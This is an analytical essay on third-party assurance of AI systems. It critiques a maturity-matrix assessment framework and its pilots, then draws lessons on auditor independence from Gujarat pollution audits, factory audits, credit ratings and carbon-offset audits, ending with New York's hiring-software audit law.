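Suppose the housing vendor compared its software with the caseworkers' current practice but never asked whether a simple points system would do just as well. Its process grade is Basic. The outcome grade is harder to assign. If tests show that the software clearly beats the caseworkers, the vendor exceeds Basic but falls short of Intermediate, because it has no evidence about alternatives.

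The matrix gives assessors much more guidance than an instruction to check that a system is "fair". But the grades depend heavily on how assessors interpret words such as "sufficient", "limited" and "great", so two sensible assessors could easily differ by a grade.

One row of the matrix, on stakeholder engagement at the value proposition stage, awards the top outcome grade when all the input from stakeholders "has not been incorporated". This is clearly a drafting slip, because the matching row for deployment has the sensible wording, but an assessor who followed the matrix literally would reward a team for ignoring its stakeholders' input. An outside user would probably have caught the error quickly.

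### From 82 grades to one rating

The 41 subcategories produce 82 grades. The assessor turns these into a rating from 1 to 4 for each of the five columns, which Kim and colleagues also call stages:

- **1, inadequate access:** the assessor could not grade something because of a lack of access.
- **2, below baseline expectations:** at least one grade is Lagging.
- **3, baseline but not best practice:** the lowest grade is Basic.
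- **4, best practice:** every grade is Intermediate or Industry-Leading.

The overall rating is the lowest of the five:

overall rating = min(the five stage ratings)

Suppose the housing vendor earns 81 Industry-Leading grades but gives caseworkers no guidance on how to use its list. Its outcome grade for end-user guidance is Lagging. Deployment and monitoring gets a 2, the other four stages get a 4, and the overall rating is 2. A rival graded Basic on everything gets a 3. If the first vendor has written the guidance but refuses to show it to the assessor, its rating falls to 1.

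The table compares the ratings with a simple average, counting Lagging as 1 and Industry-Leading as 4.

| Grades | Average grade | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 81 Industry-Leading, one withheld | 4.00 for the 81 | 1 |
| 81 Industry-Leading, one Lagging | 3.96 | 2 |
| 82 Lagging | 1.00 | 2 |
| 82 Basic | 2.00 | 3 |
| 82 Intermediate | 3.00 | 4 |

An excellent system with one serious gap gets the same rating as a system that is bad at everything. At the other end of the scale, the description of a 4 includes "state-of-the-art industry standards", but a vendor can get a 4 without any Industry-Leading grades. The template's recommendations also stop at Intermediate, so the Industry-Leading column of the matrix affects neither the rating nor the advice.

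### Should one bad grade decide the rating?

The argument for a weakest-link rule is that strengths in one area can't always make up for a failure in another. If the housing vendor used applicants' medical records illegally, excellent documentation wouldn't make that acceptable, but under an average, 81 good grades could hide the problem. An average would also encourage vendors to raise whichever grades are easiest, while a weakest-link rule gives them a reason to work on the lowest.

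Other schemes use similar rules. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, whether an AI auditor shares components such as the underlying model with the system it examines, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. This makes sense because any one weakness can undermine the whole audit. For example, tamper-proof records don't help much if the vendor controls the auditor.

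Ghanem and Al-Bander have only three scores, though, and they deliberately don't grade how much of the system each record covers. Auditors report that separately, because a tamper-proof record can still be incomplete. Kim and colleagues apply the same rule to 82 grades and count them all equally, so failing to document the modelling decisions lowers the rating as much as using data illegally.

With so many grades, mistakes by the assessor also matter a great deal. Suppose a system deserves a Basic on all 82, and the assessor wrongly marks one grade in a hundred as Lagging. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is:

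1 − 0.99⁸² ≈ 0.56

So a system that deserves a 3 would get a 2 more than half the time. If the grades were averaged instead, a single one-grade error would change the result by only about 0.01.

A 1% error rate may even be optimistic. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls on a four-level scale. They chose the same level 60.0% of the time and were within one level 96.7% of the time. That agreement is good enough for many purposes, but under a weakest-link rule, a one-level disagreement can change the overall rating. It is also probably easier to score security controls in a software project than to score whether a team explored alternatives in "great depth".

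Another problem is that inadequate access results in a 1, which looks like the worst possible result but means that the assessor doesn't know. Withholding evidence should still lower a vendor's rating, or the vendor could hide its one Lagging grade and keep a 4. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), which presents a maturity model for AI agents, instead reports a level as undetermined, with a range, when the evidence isn't enough to determine it. Of the 30 public agents it assessed, 18 received a level and 12 did not, because the language models acting as judges had not seen the necessary files.

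Under that approach, the housing vendor that withheld one document would get "undetermined, between 2 and 4". This is more informative than a 1, but the vendor would presumably cite only the 4 when selling its product. The assessor could prevent that by naming the missing document next to the rating.

A weakest-link rule seems better suited to a short list of essentials than to 82 items of very uneven importance. Naik and colleagues combine a weighted score with minimum requirements for each level. The ML Test Score, a 2017 checklist that they cite as a precedent, groups 28 tests into four sections and takes the lowest section score, so a team can fail one test and still score well, but not if it neglects a whole section. Kim and colleagues could similarly make legal compliance and the plan for responding to harm compulsory, and report everything else as a profile.

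Their template lists all 82 grades and the five stage ratings, so a careful reader can see why a system got a 2. But the housing agency's director may hear only the overall number.

### The two pilots

In the first pilot, Kim and colleagues studied a tool for tagging business documents that a private firm with more than 1,000 employees had already decommissioned. They interviewed four employees, who together covered the roles of leader, designer, developer and deployer.

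The second pilot looked at a tool for allocating housing resources at a public agency that also had more than 1,000 employees. This agency is real, unlike the invented one in the running example, and was still testing the tool. The researchers interviewed seven people: one leader, three staff who each designed, developed and deployed the system, and three end-users. Interviews in both pilots lasted between one and two hours.

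The pilots also shaped the prototype. The team drew on the first round of interviews to write the maturity matrix, then applied the matrix to the same tagging tool. They found gaps in the interview questions and filled them before starting on the housing tool. This is a sensible way to design a prototype, but the first pilot is poor evidence that the matrix works, because the team built the matrix partly around that case.

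In the tagging pilot, a leader blamed the project on the "aggressiveness" of a business that wanted to show it was doing something with AI. There was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. The firm hadn't properly consulted the people whose daily work the tool would support, and its designer described "building something that no one was asking for". Testers responded badly to the tool, and the firm never put it into use.

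In the housing pilot, an end-user wanted concrete information about the model's downstream effects but had no way to get it. Staff turnover had also left gaps in knowledge. Three successive teams had worked on the model, and the same end-user said earlier stages "felt a little messy" in their mind.

Kim and colleagues note that these problems match earlier research, and they say that uncovering them shows the framework can diagnose faults. This is a weak argument for the tagging tool. People who worked on a cancelled project usually have a good idea of why it failed, and they might have said the same things in an ordinary conversation. Kim and colleagues did not compare the framework with another method, and they had no list of known faults to show what the interviews missed.

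The housing finding is more useful because the agency could still act on it. An agency that can't tell its staff what happens to people after the model makes a recommendation will struggle to notice bad recommendations. Still, the end-user identified the problem. The assessors contributed by asking, which is valuable if nobody inside the agency had done so.

In the pilots, some people without a technical background struggled with the questions. The housing end-user, who worked directly with people in need of housing, said the framework was far outside their usual way of thinking and doubted that those people would understand the questions "at all". If so, interviewing affected people as well won't achieve much unless someone rewrites the questions. A housing applicant could probably say more about whether anyone had explained their place in the queue than about their role in "assessing the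 impact of the model".

Participants also worried about the time and money. They suggested concentrating on high-risk systems, asking people less about stages they don't know well, and replacing some interviews with emails. Emails would be cheaper, but in an interview the assessor can immediately follow up on a vague answer. The 11 interviews took a modest 11 to 22 hours in total. The pilots can't show what a full assessment would cost, because the team never examined the data, code and models, and doing so could easily take longer than the interviews.

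### Six experts and a ten-minute presentation

Kim and colleagues also interviewed six people with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They sent invitations through their own professional contacts and industry organisations, and asked recipients to pass them on. In each 90-minute session, the expert described how their organisation assessed AI, then watched a presentation of about ten minutes and gave an opinion on the framework.

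The experts were largely positive. They all expected the framework to make organisations more open about their AI, and one thought it would be "very impactful" if the whole industry adopted it. They also thought experienced assessors could learn it easily and would recover from any mistakes, partly because it resembles the internal governance that large organisations already have. That resemblance should make the framework easier to adopt, but it also raises the question of what the framework would find that internal governance misses.

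These opinions are predictions. An expert who has watched a short presentation can judge whether a stage of the lifecycle is missing, but not whether two assessors would interpret "sufficient" the same way. People recruited through a researcher's professional network may also give more favorable opinions than strangers would.

The experts' doubts are therefore more interesting than their praise. They questioned whether organisations had enough incentive to take part, and one of them, the car-company lawyer, could not imagine any organisation submitting to third-party assurance. Kim and colleagues describe their kind of assurance as "potentially voluntary", so improving the matrix won't help much if organisations won't volunteer.

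The experts also had doubts about using the matrix for general-purpose AI. The matrix is built for systems with a definite purpose, and assessors have to grade whether the team identified the primary intended use and whether the data represent the problem. A company that builds a housing advice chatbot on another firm's language model can describe the chatbot's purpose but probably can't show anyone the model's training data. The firm that trained the model has the data but can't list everything people will do with the model. If the assessor treats the missing data as a lack of access, the rating rules would give the chatbot a 1 however well it works.

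Another expert thought the framework reflected current best practice but would need a plan for keeping up with changes in AI. Kim and colleagues agree, and call for explicit procedures for updating such frameworks. Frequent updates would make it harder to compare ratings from different years, so assessors would need to state in each report which version of the matrix they used.

The interviews are least convincing as evidence that nothing similar exists, since six experts could easily have missed a public framework. When Kim and colleagues asked about other end-to-end frameworks, all six named proprietary ones or standards for internal governance. Kim and colleagues conclude that theirs fills an important gap. But MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, has published a *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance* (2025) that also uses interviews and document collection. The US Government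 Accountability Office has published a framework with questions for auditors. Both may be less complete than the Carnegie Mellon prototype.

### Assessing a system before anyone builds it

Kim and colleagues' main practical lesson from the pilots is to assess early, especially at the value proposition stage, when an organisation decides whether AI is worth using. Ideally, an assessor would return after every stage. If the budget covers only one or two visits, they think the first should come before development starts.

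They give two reasons. The first is that problems are cheaper to fix before anyone has built anything. An assessor who had asked future users of the tagging tool whether they wanted it might have saved the firm most of the cost. The second is that information is lost as people leave and those who stay forget why they made a decision. Once the third team was working on the housing model, an assessor would have struggled to work out what the first team had intended.

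A rough calculation shows when early assessment would pay. Suppose it costs £10,000 and a failed project wastes £200,000. It breaks even if it stops one doomed project for every 20 projects assessed:

£200,000 ÷ £10,000 = 20

These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores good projects that an overcautious assessor might stop. Even so, the required success rate is low enough that early assessment looks attractive for expensive systems.

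The pilots offer only limited evidence for early assessment, because Kim and colleagues assessed neither system at the value proposition stage. They looked at a tool that had failed, learned that nobody had wanted it, and inferred that an early assessment would have revealed this and made the failure cheaper. They may well be right, but an outside assessor with no power to stop a project depends on someone inside being willing to listen. If leaders started the project to be seen doing something with AI, they might not have invited an assessor, or might have carried on after a bad report.

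An assessor brought in early can examine the plan, the available data and the alternatives, but can't test a model that doesn't exist. The rating rules also don't explain how to grade later stages that haven't begun. The housing tool hadn't been deployed, for example, so it isn't clear whether the ten deployment and monitoring subcategories should count as Lagging, as withheld or not at all. An assessor could grade only the stages that have happened and leave the overall rating blank. This would also prevent a vendor from advertising a good early rating after the system had changed completely.

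Others have already proposed checking before building. NIST advises organisations to identify non-AI alternatives that might lead to more trustworthy results. The evaluation phases in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Measurement Science & Engineering (AIMSEC)* begin with defining a project's goals and data needs, and then move on to testing the model. Kim and colleagues add the recommendation that someone from outside take part at this stage.

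This may be the best use for the prototype as it stands. The value proposition grades depend mostly on conversations and short documents, which an organisation can share more easily than its data or code. A vendor would also have less to lose from a bad result, because it wouldn't yet have a product to sell. But assessors would need to make the question about non-AI alternatives compulsory, because they would regret skipping it more than any other.

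### The prototype against its own requirements

The prototype has material for all five requirements, but the pilots tested much less than the prototype contains.

| Requirement | In the prototype | In the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Process and outcomes | 41 process grades and 41 outcome grades | Interviews about process; no outcome evidence |
| Every stage and group | Questions for all six groups, with very few for end-users and affected communities | Four groups for the tagging tool and five for the housing tool; no affected communities |
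| Clear instructions | Interview questions, written grades and rating rules | Two members of the design team used them; no measure of agreement on grades |
| Concrete recommendations | Advice in the wording of the next grade up | No follow-up to see whether changes helped |
| Evidence that it works | None beyond the early tests | Two pilots and six expert interviews |

The biggest gap is in meeting the first requirement. Kim and colleagues did not collect the data the systems used, records of how well the models performed, or documentation, even though half of the 82 grades depend on such material. They present this as part of a wider problem, since outsiders often can't get this material unless a law requires it.

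Under the rating rules, both pilot systems would therefore seem to earn a 1, for inadequate access. This is an inference from the rules, not a result reported in the paper. An assessor could avoid this rating by grading outcomes from what interviewees said, but the artefacts are meant to provide an independent check on that testimony. The "inadequate access" label would also be unfair to the organisations if nobody had asked them for the files.

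The pilots also can't show whether the instructions are clear enough for two assessors to reach the same result. Two of the researchers separately analysed three interview transcripts and found substantial agreement, but they were identifying themes in what people said, such as the cost of assurance. Agreement on those themes doesn't show that they would give the housing tool the same grades.

Measuring agreement on grades would not be difficult. Naik and colleagues had their language-model judges assess the same evidence twice, and 27 of 30 levels did not change. When the judges were shown different evidence, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. Human assessors may behave differently, but the result suggests that a shared grading table isn't enough to produce agreement if assessors see different evidence. Two assessors of the housing tool who interviewed different caseworkers could disagree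 for that reason alone.

Having the designers run the pilots makes this worse. They know what they meant by "sufficient", so the wording won't confuse them as it would a stranger. They were also judging their own work, which accountants call a self-review threat. Using the framework themselves did help the designers understand its problems in detail, which is useful in early development, but someone else will have to test whether it works without them.

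PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) has financial ties to the work beyond sponsoring the centre that funded part of it. Rayid Ghani, one of the paper's two senior authors, is the centre's faculty director, and Carnegie Mellon University lists six of the 11 members of the centre's governance committee as being from PwC. PwC also sells a service called Assurance for AI, which it launched in June 2025 (PwC, 2025).

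The other funding came from NIST, through a research centre on AI measurement. Carnegie Mellon University announced in September 2024 that NIST had awarded it $6 million to set up the centre. NIST does not sell assurance services, though Kim and colleagues drew partly on its risk framework when choosing their stakeholder groups and lifecycle stages.

None of this shows that the funders influenced the results. Kim and colleagues are frank about what the pilots left out, which is unusual in promotional writing. But the finding that participants see third-party assurance as "necessary" suits PwC, and it rests on a small number of interviews conducted by the people who designed the framework, so someone without ties to the funders or the framework should check it.

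Kim and colleagues answer most of these criticisms in advance by calling their evidence exploratory rather than confirmatory. They wanted to see whether the framework was plausible and what obstacles it would face. The pilots served that purpose by revealing confusing questions, missing knowledge and timing problems that the team would probably not have found without them.

The prototype also compares fairly well with similar work because it was tried on two real systems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, found that over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals and that most had no external auditor. In the review by Kuehnert and colleagues, made-up examples were enough for some tools to count as validated.

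To confirm the framework's effectiveness, Kim and colleagues want a randomised, multi-year trial, which they describe as a true test, with professional assessors applying the framework. To test usability properly, they would also apply it to a larger number of different systems.

A much smaller study could come first. Two outside firms could independently assess the same housing tool, each with full access to the staff, data, code and model, and each submit its 82 grades. This would probably take weeks rather than years. Researchers would learn how often the firms agree, what a complete assessment costs, and whether the outcome half of the matrix is usable.

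## Evidence on auditor independence from other industries

Nobody has run an experiment on the independence of AI assessors, but *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. When plants could no longer choose or pay their auditors, and someone checked the auditors' work, false reports fell by about 80%.

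### When the polluter pays the auditor

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays an audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons. They measure pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

The system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed specific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes comparable rules for AI, such as public registers of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

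In Gujarat the safeguards didn't work. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so auditors probably weren't taking all the readings. The regulator barely looked at the reports because it thought they were inaccurate. Industry then went to court to have the audits scrapped, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up.

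### What the experiment changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 240 of them nothing changed. The other 233 came under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a *back-check* but not where it would happen.
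- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To measure false reporting, the researchers needed back-checks under the old system too. Towards the end of the second year, they sent the colleges to a sample of plants in both groups, without warning auditors that plants still under the old system might be checked. They compared each auditor's reading with the college's reading of the same pollutant at the same place. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but honest errors shouldn't consistently favour the plant.

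Under the old system, auditors underreported pollution. For airborne dust, they reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. They also reported 73% of their dust readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that contained only 19% of the back-checks. Many auditors had apparently invented numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

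Across all pollutants, the calculation for the old system was:

false compliance = (share within the limit in audits) − (share within the limit in back-checks)

84.5% − 55.7% = 28.8 percentage points

Under the new system, the gap was 23.4 points smaller, leaving about 5 points. Some auditors still shaded their figures, particularly for dust.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both groups, and the same firms reported more violations where the new rules applied, so better auditors volunteering for the new system doesn't explain the result. But when the researchers compare each firm with itself and also subtract the back-check readings, the estimate has the expected sign but could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

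### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

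The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The reductions in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

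The average also depends on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had bad records. They tentatively estimate the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but say these estimates depend on strong assumptions.

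### Which parts of the reform mattered

Each treated plant got all the reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy only one reform, for example by setting up a central fund to pay AI assessors without back-checks on their work.

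Pay for accuracy started a year later, so there is some evidence on its effect. When it began, the pollution levels that auditors reported at treated plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. The researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else could have caused the rise, but pay for accuracy is the most likely explanation. There is a weaker hint about back-checks. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked under the old system became more accurate under that system, perhaps because they realised that it could happen again.

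The design shows that higher income did not make audit firms more honest in general, because firms that worked in both groups still reported less truthfully under the old system. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other, because without random assignment plants can still shop for a lenient auditor, and without checks a dishonest auditor can take a higher fee and keep misreporting.

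Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor without input from auditors or officials, and plants pay a fixed price. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that India's national Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment. The national scheme has been slow to start; on 30 December 2025, the environment ministry was still announcing which bidders were eligible to run it. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and weak transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

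### Factory auditors

Studies of other industries cover more auditors but have weaker designs. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyses nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. A single auditing firm carried out all of them, mostly for multinational companies that buy from these suppliers. The audits found an average of 6.5 violations each, such as blocked exits or excessive working hours.

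Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, which let them separate the auditors' influence from lasting differences between factories. They also accounted for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next.

| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
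| The team's best-trained member has taken one more auditing course | 0.14 more |
| The team is all-female, compared with all-male | 6% more |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added fewer. A graduate degree made no clear difference. These findings support training assessors in auditing skills, which is cheaper than looking for people with more degrees.

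The 8% difference is small compared with the results in Gujarat. The two studies measure different things, but changing who pays probably achieves much less by itself than the full Gujarat package. Buyers in this study also nearly always decided who would pay, so suppliers had less control over their auditors than Gujarat plants did.

The main weakness is that nobody repeated these audits. A returning auditor may report fewer violations because of a cosy relationship with the managers, or because they know which apparent problems are harmless. Short and colleagues favour rotating auditors, but their data can't show which team was right. Missed violations can be serious. Short and colleagues cite a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012, weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

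### Bond ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but the agencies later began charging the *issuers*, meaning the companies whose bonds they rate. Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched in 1974, after its rival Moody's.

In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds, which served as a benchmark. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. After S&P began charging bond issuers instead, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The increase occurred only for bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, either because it could expect a higher fee or because the bond was riskier.

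Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that after agencies began charging issuers, the accuracy and timeliness of their default predictions improved relative to those of agencies that investors paid. In the paper's interpretation, the rise that Jiang and colleagues found reflects more informative ratings. One possible reason is that issuers share more information when they pay for a rating, though a larger agency budget could have the same effect.

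More recent comparisons don't clearly favour either issuer-paid or investor-paid ratings. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Investors can also want flattering ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) finds that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Such upgrades could help investors avoid the extra capital that regulators require for riskier holdings.

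The same could happen if the city housing agency paid for the assessment of its ranking software. Before buying the software, the agency wants to know about its faults, but once the director has announced the launch, the agency may prefer a clean report as much as the vendor does.

### Certificates and carbon credits

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard that works much like ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. In case studies of nine certified organisations, Boiral (2007) found that what people did differed from what managers said about the standard, and that some procedures existed mainly for show. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek firms, also notes that certification does not always improve environmental performance.

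An independent certifier wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the certificate covers procedures rather than results. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, had to report pollution levels, so a repeat measurement could show that they were wrong.

Carbon offsets are harder to audit. A company earns credits for emissions that its project supposedly prevented, so an auditor has to judge what would have happened without the project. Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Flawed third-party audits undermine the credibility of carbon offset markets*, question whether these audits are reliable. They looked at 95 projects that auditors had approved but that earlier research had flagged for overstating their benefits. The projects were on the registry run by Verra, the largest in the voluntary market. Giles calls this "evidence of a structural problem with the auditing program", in Mongabay's *Independent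 auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025).

Verra objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers deliberately picked projects they knew to be faulty, out of 2,485 on the registry. This is a fair objection to using the study to estimate how often audits fail, although nobody knows how many of the other projects are sound. The study also has no comparison group of auditors the projects didn't pay, so it can't show that the payment caused the failures. Some of these errors would probably occur no matter who paid the auditors, since nobody can measure how much forest would have been cut down without a project.

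### The value of knowledge and reputation

Random assignment wastes what people know about each other. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a separate Gujarat experiment that doubled the regulator's own inspections at some plants and required the extra visits to be random. Compliance improved only slightly. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The paper's simulations suggest that the inspections the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

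This is consistent with the audit trial, in which every plant received an auditor and only the choice of auditor was random. It suggests that a body overseeing AI assessors should assign them at random but use its judgement to decide which systems to examine most closely. For example, a housing tool that has already attracted complaints should get more attention than one picked at random.

Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's books. An AI assessor who has to understand ten years of housing records also needs a long time. Assessors could be drawn at random every three years, for example, so that they have time to learn the system but can't expect the vendor to renew the contract.

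Under Gujarat's old system, a good reputation had some value to auditors, but reputation didn't prevent more than a quarter of readings from being falsely reported as compliant. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that some auditors did good work even under this system. These auditors seem to have earned more, though the estimates are imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The researchers suspect that good auditors used their reputations to protect selected clients from scrutiny.

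### How back-checks change the incentive to tell the truth

Suppose an assessor suspects that the housing tool treats disabled applicants unfairly. The fee is £40,000. Testing the tool properly costs the assessor £30,000, while a clean report based on hardly any testing costs £10,000. Future work from the vendor would be worth £50,000 in profit. The chance of getting it is 80% after a clean report and 20% after a critical one. The assessor's gain from a false report is then:

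(£30,000 − £10,000) + (0.8 − 0.2) × £50,000 = £50,000

If a public body assigns assessors at random and pays a flat fee, an assessor's future work no longer depends on the verdict. The second term disappears, and the assessor no longer has that reason to please the vendor. But random assignment doesn't give the assessor a reason to run the tests, since skipping them still saves £20,000.

Back-checks can supply that reason. Lying stops being profitable when:

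(chance of a check) × (chance that it exposes the lie) × (loss if caught) > gain from lying

With a 20% chance of a check, as in Gujarat, the loss has to exceed these amounts:

| Arrangement | Gain from lying | Loss needed if a check always exposes the lie | Loss needed if it does so half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor chooses and pays | £50,000 | £250,000 | £500,000 |
| Random assignment and a flat fee | £20,000 | £100,000 | £200,000 |

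The loss could be future work, if the public body stops hiring assessors it catches lying. An honest assessment earns £10,000 in profit, so a £100,000 loss equals ten jobs. An assessor who expects only five more jobs would still do better by lying. Raising the fee to £50,000 would double the profit on honest work, so losing slightly more than five jobs would be enough to deter a lie. Without back-checks, the higher fee would not deter lying, because a dishonest assessor would collect it too.

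### What a back-check on an AI system would measure

Companies pay for most third-party audits of their own algorithms, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander. Firms in Gujarat also paid their own auditors before the reform there. Ghanem and Al-Bander give their highest grade for independence from the client only when another party appoints and pays the auditor, and the auditor has enforceable rights of access. The Gujarat reform's changes to how auditors are appointed and paid would be fairly easy to copy, but its back-checks are harder because they require something that a second person can measure again.

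Some AI measurements are easier to repeat than pollution readings. If the vendor preserves the exact model and test data, a second assessor can recalculate the selection ratio for disabled applicants and should get the same number. This works only if the vendor can't swap the files. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day, and a vendor could similarly submit an adjusted version of its model for the assessment. To prevent this, the public body could require the software to log every ranking in a record the vendor can't alter. Similarly, some Gujarat factories now have devices that send live emissions readings.

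Back-checks of AI systems that give varying answers need to allow for chance. Suppose a housing advice chatbot gives harmful advice 5% of the time, and two honest assessors each test it with 200 different questions. Their results could differ by four percentage points by chance alone, so treating every such gap as dishonesty would punish honest assessors.

Judgements about process are harder still. If one assessor thinks a team explored alternatives to AI in "great depth" and another disagrees, neither is necessarily lying. Suppose back-checks expose half of all false reports but also wrongly condemn 10% of honest ones. In the earlier example with random assignment, the penalty needed to deter lying rises from £200,000 to £250,000:

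£20,000 ÷ (0.2 × (0.5 − 0.1)) = £250,000

An honest assessor would then face an expected loss of £5,000 per job (0.2 × 0.1 × £250,000), half the profit. Good assessors might well leave the market. It would be wiser to base heavy penalties only on facts that a second assessor can verify, such as whether the first ran the tests in the report.

A back-checker also has to be able to notice what the first assessor missed. This is a particular concern when AI systems do the checking, because two checkers built on the same underlying model may share blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe such overlap between an AI system and its AI auditor by the correlation between their misses, and the same approach works for two auditors. If each misses 20% of faults independently, both miss only 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%:

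0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12

Waiting for real outcomes would avoid some of these problems, but it takes too long, and the housing tool affects the outcomes. An applicant who gets a flat because of a high ranking probably won't become homeless, so even a correct prediction will look wrong.

Planted faults may be the best substitute. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract by Rahman in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator can't reasonably ask a factory to pollute a river as a test, but it can corrupt the records in a copy of the housing software without harming anyone. The assessor must not be able to tell the copy from the real system, or they could be careful only when they are being tested.

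Even perfect back-checks would not supply the penalties that made Gujarat's dirtiest plants clean up. Audits there were also compulsory, although roughly 30% of plants in the study still failed to submit one in a given year. Where AI assurance is voluntary, a vendor that can't choose its assessor may decide not to be assessed. Random assignment also requires every assessor in the pool to be competent, and few people are qualified to assess AI.

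A large public buyer could test this reform on its own suppliers by making an assessment a condition of every contract. Half of the vendors would choose and pay their own assessor. The buyer would assign the rest an assessor at random, with a flat fee and back-checks. It would then plant one serious fault in each system and count the clean reports. If the reform reduced false reports as much as it did in Gujarat, from about 29% to 5%, roughly 36 assessments in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If it reduced them only to 20%, the buyer would need about 350 in each group.

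## Audits of algorithms required by law

A company that expects a bad result can decline a voluntary assessment. New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023, and the EU now requires them of the largest online platforms. By late 2024, researchers could find New York audits from only about 30 organisations. In the EU's first round, all 19 platforms covered by the requirement published an audit, and 18 of the audits were negative. In New York, employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, whereas in the EU the regulator names the platforms that need an audit. This probably explains much more of the difference than the auditors' skill does.

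### New York's rules for hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* bars employers from using certain software to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it.

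The law covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40% and an interview 60%, the law doesn't apply. If the employer keeps the same software but splits the 60% equally between an interview and a written test, the score becomes the heaviest criterion and the law applies.

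The core of the audit is a calculation for each group of applicants:

impact ratio = (the group's selection rate) ÷ (the highest selection rate of any group)

Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. These are some of the figures from the city's own worked example:

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
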